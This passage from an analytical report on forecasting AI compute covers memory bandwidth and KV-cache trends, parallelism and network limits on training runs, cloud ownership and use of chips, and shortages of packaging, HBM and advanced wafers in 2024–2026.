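Total memory bandwidth was growing faster than total computing power, which may seem odd given the memory wall. Epoch AI estimated total bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type. The hardest part was separating sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200, which Nvidia reports together, so Epoch AI inferred the mix from six pieces of public information. Under other assumptions about chip variants, estimated growth ranges from 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70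 million terabytes a second, though some may never have been used.

Memory bandwidth has nearly kept pace with arithmetic speed in recent chips, probably because chipmakers responded to the demand for memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth. The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 2.5 times its arithmetic speed at the same numerical precision. A forecaster who extended the older trend for single chips would have expected bandwidth to fall further behind.

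The May article and the Index differ mainly in the workloads they assume. The May article treated every request as new, so the chips had to process the whole prompt and arithmetic mattered a great deal. Epoch AI acknowledged at the time that it had left out multi-turn conversations. The Index assumes that nearly all the context is already cached, which makes memory and links more important.

The 4.6-fold growth came in the year when buyers moved from Hopper chips such as the H200 to Blackwell, an unusually large step for this kind of work. Most of that year was over before the May article appeared, so the Index does not disprove the article's forecast, which might still fit the next few years. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will slow toward 3.3-fold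 a year. The next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold for the move from Hopper to Blackwell.

### Could memory trends have predicted agents?

Someone in 2022 using memory trends to predict when a model could keep 128,000 tokens of context, enough for long programming tasks, would naturally have started with GPT-3. Each of its 96 layers stores a key and a value for every token, and each of these contains 12,288 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 4.7 megabytes per token, or about 600 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. One user's cache of keys and values would have filled the memory of eight H100s, leaving no room for the model.

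Memory per chip grew 3.6-fold between the H100 and the GB300, while the cache shrank more than 130-fold, mostly because of better model design. Kimi K2.6 stores 128,000 tokens in about 4.5 gigabytes. Epoch AI found that memory per chip had been doubling about every four years, a trend that would give a 2026 chip 160 gigabytes. At the old cache size, a single agent would still need four of those chips, so a forecaster using that trend would have concluded that such agents were many years from being affordable.

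The same calculation would have been more useful for predicting what engineers would work on. It shows that the cache was the obstacle, and designers did work hard to compress it. This fits Rosenberg's view that bottlenecks direct invention, and modestly supports the claim that hardware trends predict the direction of research. But the calculation could not have shown which method would succeed or how much it would shrink the cache.

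Bandwidth could also support some predictions about the business of AI. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post online by May 2024, drew the conclusion in its title. The worked example supports this conclusion because a rack with 869 users produces 580 times as many tokens as the same rack with one, so a provider with few customers has to spread the rack's cost over far fewer tokens.

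The arrival of agents is harder to find in the memory data, because bandwidth grew steadily both before and after they became useful. More memory would have let early agents such as AutoGPT keep longer records, but they also needed training on tasks with many steps.

Agents also increased demand for CPUs, which a memory forecast leaves out, because they run programs and use tools, and much of that work happens on CPUs. Quartz reports that AMD, which sells both CPUs and GPUs, used to see one CPU for every four or eight GPUs in chatbot systems and now sees agent systems moving toward one CPU per GPU. AMD benefits from making this claim, but the change apparently surprised the company too, since it doubled its forecast for the server CPU market in less than six months.

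## Networking and cloud: joining many chips and renting them out

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 40,000 years to do that much arithmetic. To finish in three months, a company needs about 160,000 H100s working on the same model and a network that keeps them synchronized. Most leading AI companies also need to rent chips. The network limits how large a single training run can be, and the supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run and how many users it can serve.

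### Four ways to split a model

One chip also has far too little memory. Training a model with a trillion weights takes about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s.

Training proceeds in steps, with one batch of text per step and an update to the weights at the end of each. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to divide this work:

| Split | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often |
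|---|---|---|---|
| By data | The whole model and part of the batch | Corrections to all the weights | Once per step |
| Within layers | A slice of each layer's weights | Partial results for its tokens | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| By groups of layers | Several consecutive layers | The last layer's output for each token | At each boundary between groups |
| By experts | Some of the model's expert sub-networks | Each token's intermediate values | In every layer that has experts |

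The last split applies only to mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.6, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks.

Splitting a model by groups of layers sends little data between chips but can leave them idle, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces and feed them through one after another. With 8 groups of layers and a single piece, each chip is idle seven-eighths of the time. With 56 pieces, the idle time falls to 7 ÷ (7 + 56), or 11%. Newer schedules remove nearly all the idle time by postponing some calculations until a chip would otherwise be waiting.

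Companies combine several splits. The training run for Falcon-180B, an open model from Abu Dhabi, used 4,096 GPUs: 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 groups of layers, with every layer sliced 8 ways. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give formulas for the traffic. For a model of GPT-3's size, split like Falcon and trained on 4 million tokens per step, the formulas give these totals:

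- 0.7 trillion numbers per step between groups of layers
- 22 trillion between copies of the model
- 132 trillion between slices of the same layer

The slices therefore need the fastest links. At two bytes per number, each GPU receives about 65 gigabytes per step from the other slices. The transfer takes 0.14 seconds over the links inside an H100 server, but 1.3 seconds over the links between servers. The arithmetic for the whole step takes about 2.6 seconds, so using the slower links could make training take up to 50% longer.

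### Fast links and slower ones

Nvidia's name for its fast links is NVLink. Between servers or racks, data usually travels over slower networks such as InfiniBand. The table shows Nvidia's specifications in gigabytes per second, per GPU and in one direction. (Nvidia usually advertises NVLink speeds as the total of both directions, which is twice as high.)

| GPU | NVLink speed | GPUs joined by NVLink | Speed between servers or racks |
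|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 150 | 8 | 6 |
| A100 (2020) | 300 | 8 | 25 |
| H100 (2022) | 450 | 8 | 50 |
| GB300 (2025) | 900 | 72 | 100 |

Links have not always improved as fast as chips. From the A100 to the H100, 16-bit arithmetic became three times faster, but the links between servers became only twice as fast. From the H100 to the GB300, arithmetic became about 2.5 times faster, while NVLink and the network between servers both doubled in speed. The bigger change was the number of GPUs joined by NVLink, which rose from 8 to 72. Developers can now split a layer across a whole rack without using the slower network.

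A rack is a natural limit for these connections because copper cables carry data this fast for only a couple of meters. Longer connections use light in glass fiber, and converting between electrical signals and light consumes power. In March 2025 Nvidia announced switches with the converters built into the same package as the switch chip, which it claimed use 3.5 times less power. Google already uses optical switches to connect its TPUs. Its Ironwood generation (2025) connects up to 9,216 chips in one system, but each chip links directly to only a few neighbors, so the number isn't comparable with Nvidia's 72.

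Optical links can raise bandwidth and save power, but they do little to reduce delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter through fiber, so crossing a 400-meter building takes about 2 microseconds.

### When extra chips stop paying off

Training a bigger model in the same three months takes more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Smaller pieces need more data per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, d has to be about 900 for the arithmetic to take as long as moving the data. Traffic between chips also grows relative to the arithmetic as the pieces shrink.

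Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest combination of the four splits. For three-month runs on H100s, they found that data movement pushes the chips below 80% of the efficiency a single chip can sustain once a run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its links were faster relative to its computing speed.

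The H100 limit is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, companies will reach the limit about 2.3 years after Grok 4, in late 2027. They could exceed it, but each extra chip would contribute less.

The limit moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Where efficiency begins to fall |
|---|---|
| H100s with their normal links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
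| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Any number of H100s joined at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Normal hardware, batches that grow faster with model size | 3 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10³³ |

The last row uses two published formulas for how large a batch can be. Their results differ by a factor of a thousand, but either would raise the limit more than faster links alone. So whether the network will soon hold back training depends mainly on how large batches can be, which is still unsettled.

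The simulator is optimistic in some ways, such as ignoring chip failures, which are common in large clusters. Cost could also become a serious obstacle before the network does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

### The latency wall

A company can make up for limited bandwidth, at a price, by buying more chips and links. Latency, the delay before a message arrives, is a harder limit, because training steps have to happen in order. However many chips a company owns:

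number of steps × minimum time per step ≤ training time

The number of training steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N weights needs about 20N tokens, so with B tokens per batch, training takes about 20N ÷ B steps.

The minimum time per step depends on the number of layers. Epoch AI assumes two matrix multiplications per layer, once on the way forward to make the prediction and once on the way back to compute the corrections. Each of the four has a delay of about 9 microseconds, which covers both starting the calculation and exchanging the results. For a model with 120 layers:

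4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds per step

Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough time for 1.8 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is the right amount for 360 trillion weights. By the six-operations rule, this takes about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10³¹. Adding chips would not allow a larger run in that time with the same method.

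Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed for a given number of tokens, so a model with twice as many weights can be trained in the same three months. The larger model also needs twice as many tokens, so the limit on compute rises fourfold. Halving the number of layers has the same effect. Training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit ninefold.

Larger batches eventually stop helping, however. A batch is a sample of text, and the correction computed from it is partly noise. A larger sample reduces the noise, but once the correction is accurate, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite a formula for the progress made in one step:

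progress = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

When the batch size equals the noise scale, a step achieves half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that to two-thirds, so twice the work yields only a third more progress. Better models have a larger noise scale, because their remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. This lets batches grow as models improve, but nobody has established how quickly.

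Models with fewer, wider layers are a less certain way around the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance such models lose. The number of layers in existing models has grown at nearly the rate they assume for batch size, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

Latency has no practical effect on today's training, because a typical matrix multiplication takes a millisecond or more on each chip, over a hundred times longer than the latency. But latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance, according to Epoch AI, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most that technology similar to today's allows. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they would reach the latency limit in early 2032, though few companies could pay for runs that large.

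### Training across several sites

It is hard to secure enough power for a very large data center in one place, so companies have a reason to connect several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training across sites "distributed" when one organization coordinates the run, although other writers call it "decentralized." Splitting the work by data suits this kind of training best, because the sites exchange corrections only once per step. Slicing layers across sites would involve hundreds of long-distance exchanges per step.

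Epoch AI calculated the delay for a deliberately difficult case, a fiber loop of 11,000 kilometers joining data centers across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop and must do so twice per training step, so a 300-day run could have at most 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, the size rumored for GPT-4, that allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Distance is therefore not much of an obstacle if batches can be that large.

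Bandwidth matters more. For a model with 16 trillion weights stored at one byte each, exchanging corrections through a single fast switch takes about 5 seconds per step, which limits a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can use many switches and fibers in parallel, and Epoch AI estimates that the connections feasible by 2030 would support 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Google has reportedly trained at least one large model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers, but the distances between them are not public. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the news site Transformer, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to link its sites. By December 2025, Microsoft, Google and others were building interconnected gigawatt data centers, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over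 the internet scale?* (2025). These investments are good evidence that companies want the option of training a model across distant sites, but weaker evidence that anyone has done so over thousands of kilometers.

Single sites have also grown faster than some observers expected. When the largest clusters had about 100,000 GPUs, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that training at one site was nearing its limit. By May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing power had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training out.

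At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, Prometheus could do about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. That is five times Grok 4's compute but an eighth of the level at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to reduce efficiency. The network is therefore not yet the main limit on the largest runs, so better links alone would not be a sign of faster progress. If site capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a single site could reach that level in early 2028.

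Reinforcement learning may make the limit even less important. Much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which separate groups of chips can do without constant communication. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute keeps growing, the limits for conventional training will be a weaker guide to how much compute goes into a model.

### How cloud companies came to supply AI

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. Customers no longer had to buy enough machines for their busiest day, and they could start a project without buying any. Microsoft and Google later built similar businesses.

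Sharing machines saves money because customers are busy at different times. Suppose 100 companies each need 10 computers on average, with a standard deviation of 10. To cover demand two standard deviations above average, each company has to own 30 computers, or 3,000 across all 100 companies. If the companies' needs vary independently, their combined demand averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of only 100. A cloud provider can then cover demand two standard deviations above average with 1,200 computers.

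Savings like these helped justify data centers far larger than most customers could have filled. When AI companies began to need thousands of chips, the cloud companies already had land, power contracts, experienced staff and profits to invest. But not all their data centers had suitable networks, because computers that serve websites exchange much less data than chips that train a model. Microsoft had to build a special cluster for GPT-3.

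AlexNet and the 2017 transformer needed GPUs but not the cloud, because each ran on one machine. The cloud probably helped large language models mainly by letting young companies use equipment they could not have afforded to build. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company growing that fast would have struggled to build enough data centers of its own, because it would have had to start paying for them years before the revenue arrived.

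Developers also deliver their models through the cloud. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through services that many businesses already use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for these customers could add about 25% to the compute OpenAI rents itself.

But AI has weakened the original argument for pooling. The largest customers want huge numbers of chips all the time, and their demand tends to rise together. Some now rent entire data centers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. In a deal like this, the owner is more like a landlord than like the cloud companies of 2006, which shared their machines among many customers.

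### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, largely because it designs its own TPUs.

Use looks quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

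| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own data centers |

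The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use AI chips for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show, and because Google rents many out.

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. Companies had bought about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If 16 million were running, the five used 38% of them. If installation took longer and only 12 million were running, the five used about half. The rest went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and other uses. A forecaster who used total chip sales to measure the leading developers' compute would therefore count many chips those developers don't use.

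Owning chips does not guarantee a lead in AI either. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, but Anthropic now rents it. When companies can rent chips from each other, data on who uses chips are more informative than data on who owns them, but harder to obtain.

A developer's total compute is also a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. A three-month run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 9% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute that year to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI's capacity doubled, it could run about twice as many experiments or serve about twice as many users, but we could not predict from its capacity what the experiments would discover.

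Growth in cloud capacity has so far favored the developers with the fastest-growing demand. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their share is now 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Well before then, they would find it hard to grow faster than the total supply. The market already seems tight, since the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. As their share grows, forecasts of their progress will depend more on how many chips the industry can make and less on how many the two companies can take from other users.

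## How the shortage moves from one component to the next

An AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, and a building with enough electricity to run it. A shortage of any of these limits how much computing power the industry can add. In late 2024 the scarcest input was packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. In 2025 it was memory, and by late 2026 the most advanced processor silicon was also scarce. If shortages follow a predictable order, they could help forecast how fast computing power will grow and which problems engineers will work on next.

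### Two formulas for bottlenecks

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps less than people expect, because the other parts take as long as before. Engineers now write Amdahl's law like this:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a coding agent takes ten minutes to fix a bug. The model spends eight minutes writing, and the tests take two minutes on ordinary processors. A chip that runs the model ten times faster cuts the eight minutes to 0.8, so the job takes 2.8 minutes and is about 3.6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast chip would make the job only five times faster. With the ten-times-faster chip, testing takes 71% of the time instead of 20%, so halving the testing time would now save more than halving the writing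 time.

Amdahl's law describes steps that follow one another. A stricter rule applies to parts that go into the same product:

output = the smallest of (supply of each part ÷ amount needed per unit)

Suppose a chip needs two pieces of processor silicon, eight stacks of memory and one place on a packaging line, and that in one quarter suppliers can deliver 3 million pieces of silicon, 8 million stacks and 1.2 million packaging places. That is enough silicon for 1.5 million chips and enough packaging for 1.2 million, but the industry can make only 1 million because of the memory. More silicon or packaging would not raise output. With 20% more memory, output would rise to 1.2 million, and packaging would then be a limit too. A new design can also lower the limit without any change in supply. If the next chip needed twelve stacks, 8 million stacks would be enough for only 667,000 chips.

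This rule is too strict over several years, because designers can find ways to use less of a scarce part. It is more accurate over a few months, when designs are fixed.

### Do bottlenecks steer invention?

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, used bottlenecks to explain what engineers choose to work on. An imbalance between the parts of a process gives a company a reason to improve one part rather than another, which the general wish to cut costs does not. The company can't get the full benefit of one improvement until it fixes the part that now lags behind. Rosenberg called such imbalances focusing devices.

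One of Rosenberg's examples is high-speed steel, which its inventors exhibited in Paris in 1900. Tools made from it cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of about 20. Existing machines could not take the strain, so manufacturers redesigned their frames, drives and controls. The new gear systems proved useful well beyond the original problem. Rosenberg concluded that the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it, which makes the gain hard to forecast.

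Sometimes nobody can fix the lagging part. Armorers responded to firearms by making plate armor heavier, until a suit made for a French duke in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the mid-1600s, most infantry wore nothing stronger than leather.

The historian Thomas Hughes made a similar argument about electric power in *Networks of Power* (1983). He called the part of a system that holds back the rest a "reverse salient", a military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. In Thomas Edison's direct-current system, the reverse salient was the high cost of sending power over long distances. Someone who recognized this in the 1880s could have predicted that engineers would work on the problem, but probably not that they would solve it with a rival system, alternating current.

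These histories are weak evidence that bottlenecks predict invention because most of them start with successes, as do the studies that traced breakthroughs backwards. Rosenberg himself wrote that historical examples prove nothing on their own.

### A test in chip manufacturing

*Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) came closer to a real test. It studied all ten new generations of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than the leading machine of its day, and customers wanted finer detail. Yet one replacement took eleven years and three never happened, although a comparison of the machines alone would have predicted ten quick replacements.

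Adner and Kapoor looked for the explanation in the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Chipmakers must use both with the machine. They counted articles about mask and resist problems in the industry's leading journal and classed the five generations with an above-average count as having serious problems. They also measured how much the older machine improved after its rival appeared, mainly through better lenses, masks and resists.

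| Mask and resist problems | Later improvement in the older machine | Cases | Time for the new machine to overtake the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Small | 4 | 3 years on average |
| Minor | Large | 1 | 7 years |
| Serious | Large | 3 | More than 11 years on average |
| Serious | Small | 2 | Never did |

The eleven-year replacement involved a machine that used 248-nanometer light and went on sale in 1988. The machine needed a new kind of resist, which took chemists years to develop. Conference papers about that resist peaked in 1994, and sales of the machine took off as the number of papers fell.

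The results support the idea that problems in surrounding components affect the pace of change, but they are not forecasts. The article counts include the first five years after each launch, and the measure of improvement uses the older machine's whole later history, so neither was available at launch. Ten cases from one industry are also few to divide among four groups. In the last group, Adner and Kapoor had expected the new machines, which used electron beams and X-rays, to take over quickly once chemists solved the resist problem, but another generation replaced the old machine first.

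Still, the study gives AI forecasters a reason to check both a new chip's published speed and whether the memory, packaging and data centers it needs will be ready.

### Finding the scarcest part of an AI chip

TSMC makes processors on silicon discs called wafers. Its CoWoS packaging then places each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. To find out whether wafers, packaging or HBM was scarcest, Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon produced each quarter. It multiplied those numbers by the amount of each input in a chip, allowed for manufacturing failures, and divided the result by the world supply of that input.

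The resulting share indicates how much more the AI companies could obtain by outbidding everyone else:

largest possible increase without new capacity = 1 ÷ AI's share of supply

With a 10% share, they could in principle get ten times as much. With 98%, they could get only 2% more, and any further growth would have to wait for new production lines. Here are Epoch AI's estimates for the four companies together:

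| Input | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| Memory (HBM) | 64% | 85% | 97% |

AI chips used only about 7% of advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, because phones and computers use the same production lines. Wafers were therefore a softer limit. AI companies could get more of them by paying more, as long as the other customers were willing to give some up.

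The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded its capacity quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory did not keep up, as HBM sales grew by about half between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 while packaging capacity almost doubled. Newer chips such as Nvidia's B300 also carry about twice as much memory as the H200.

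The share is a better sign of scarcity for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compares packaging demand with estimated capacity, so idle production lines would lower the share. For HBM, it compares demand with the value of all HBM sold. If AI chips were the only product using HBM, their share would be 100% even in a glut. Some of the HBM share's rise to 97% came from US export controls that took effect in December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM beforehand and could buy far less afterward, which left more for American designers and raised their share.

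Sold-out capacity is more direct evidence that memory was scarce. Jacobs reports in *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* that SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, had already sold all of its 2026 output by the time it announced its third-quarter 2025 results.

Epoch AI's analysis of 2025 puts the four companies' share of packaging capacity at over 90%, whereas *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts it at 80% to 85%. The two figures cover different periods. Packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so the higher figure covers roughly November 2024 to November 2025, which includes the months when the shortage was worst. The lower figure describes supply after the shortage eased in the second quarter of 2025. Weighting the quarterly shares by capacity gives an average of 87% for the calendar year and about 89% for the twelve months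 from November 2024. The small remaining gap may come from differences in how Epoch AI counted unsold and unfinished chips in the two estimates.

Cost is a less reliable guide to the bottleneck, because a cheap part can hold up production as easily as an expensive one. Epoch AI found that HBM rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Packaging was the tightest input at a time when it made up less than a fifth of the cost. HBM's share grew partly because each chip contains more of it, so it would have risen somewhat even without a shortage.

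### Several shortages at once

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. It also expected advanced processor wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, because Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips would use TSMC's 3-nanometer process. A month later, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC already could not meet demand for 3-nanometer wafers, even after raising capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 a month, and that observers expected prices to rise 15% in the second half of the year.

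SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Epoch AI's figure of 10% for 2025 is not directly comparable because it also covers the older 5-nanometer generation. But the increase is real, since Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to the 3-nanometer process at about the same time. With a 60% share, AI companies could still get about 70% more wafers by outbidding phone makers, compared with only 16% more at an 86% share.

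*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging was still in short supply in the third quarter of 2026, as were TSMC's two newest processes. Memory was getting scarcer. Samsung has sold all the HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, that it can make in 2027, and it expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix estimates that demand for HBM is about twice the supply. Both companies profit when customers fear a shortage, but ten large buyers have acted as though they believe the warnings by signing long-term contracts with Samsung.

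Smaller parts can now cause delays too. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, has also named optical components and circuit boards as bottlenecks.

Finished chips also need buildings and electricity, which Epoch AI's component data leave out. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Memory was the tightest part of chip production at that time, so Microsoft's bottleneck differed from the industry's. Companies can sometimes work around the power grid, as xAI did by using gas turbines at its first Memphis site.

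Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build. If the computing power of chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will rise almost sevenfold in that time. Companies therefore have to start building data centers for chips that are not yet on sale. The long build time helps forecasters, because a gigawatt site that will open in late 2028 should usually be visible by late 2026. Meta's Hyperion, for instance, is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest site operating now.

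If companies plan well, we should expect simultaneous shortages. A company that foresees a memory shortage has little reason to buy extra packaging, so well-informed companies would tend to expand all their inputs together until all were about equally tight. The better they plan, the less an outsider can learn by looking for a single bottleneck.

### Did each shortage show where money and effort went next?

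Investment in packaging rose in response to the shortage, but Epoch AI's quarterly shares would have been a late signal of the expansion. Taking the middle of each range, packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and analysts expected 1.4-fold growth in 2026. Growth was fastest before and during the tightest quarters because TSMC was responding to a shortage that had begun in 2023. A forecaster who waited for AI's share to reach 98% before predicting faster growth would have made that prediction just before growth slowed.

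The memory shortage also attracted investment. Samsung plans to raise its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*. Over 90% of that would go to its chip business, which includes processors as well as memory. Epoch AI cites reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them.

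The engineering response is harder to date. Nvidia's prefill chip, which avoids HBM, is consistent with engineers designing around a shortage. But DeepSeek introduced its method for compressing the KV cache in 2024, a year before memory became the input in shortest supply. Moving data was already slow and expensive, so engineers had a reason to save memory whether or not HBM was scarce.

Processor wafers fit the theory least well. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in The Decoder. A shortage leads to investment only if the supplier believes that demand will last. *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* suggests that TSMC was cautious because a collapse in demand could leave it with idle production lines, as happened after a surge of spending during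 the pandemic.

Shortages predicted fairly well where suppliers would invest, though this was easy to predict because companies usually expand production of whatever has sold out. They were less useful for predicting when suppliers would invest or how much. Product plans gave better warning of the next shortage. Anyone who knew in 2024 that the next Nvidia chips would hold twice as much memory, or in 2025 that four companies were moving to the same 3-nanometer process, could have worked out where demand would rise.

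Growth can continue during a shortage. The four companies' spending on components rose from $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $17.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At least one input was in short supply throughout those two years.

### Can high prices end the shortages?

Economists would expect shortages like these to shrink even if nobody predicted them, because when a part becomes expensive, some customers use less of it, designers look for alternatives, and suppliers convert other production lines to make it. All three have happened. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* reports that the contract price of DRAM, the ordinary memory used in computers and phones, rose from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November as manufacturers moved production to HBM. Samsung now expects worldwide smartphone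 shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

Weaker phone sales also free up processor wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for smartphones would be enough to make about 700,000 Rubin GPUs.

Shifting production to the memory that AI companies need tends to pass the shortage on to other buyers. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses wafer capacity that could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. To produce more DRAM, Samsung and SK Hynix have converted lines that made flash memory, which is used in solid-state drives. Computer Weekly's *Chip makers warn of a looming shortage in DRAM and SSD* reported that this would make those drives scarce too.

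As AI's share of a component's supply grows, AI companies also have less left to take from other buyers. In 2024 they could outbid many other users of advanced wafers, but by the end of 2025 almost nobody else was left to outbid for HBM. High component prices have not discouraged AI companies much, partly because components make up a modest part of a chip's price. In the last quarter of 2025, AI chips sold for about $60 billion, more than three times what the four designers spent on components.

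The brokerage KB Securities expects memory's share of investment in AI infrastructure to rise from 14% in 2025 to 40% in 2026 and 57% in 2027 (Kim, *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*). It also expects the largest cloud companies to invest 60% more in 2027 than in 2026. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything except memory will rise by only about 15% in 2027 (1.6 × 43 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.15). A forecaster who assumed that 60% more investment meant 60% more computing power would then be far too optimistic. KB's figures need some caution because KB also argues in the same analysis that shares in Samsung and SK Hynix are too cheap.

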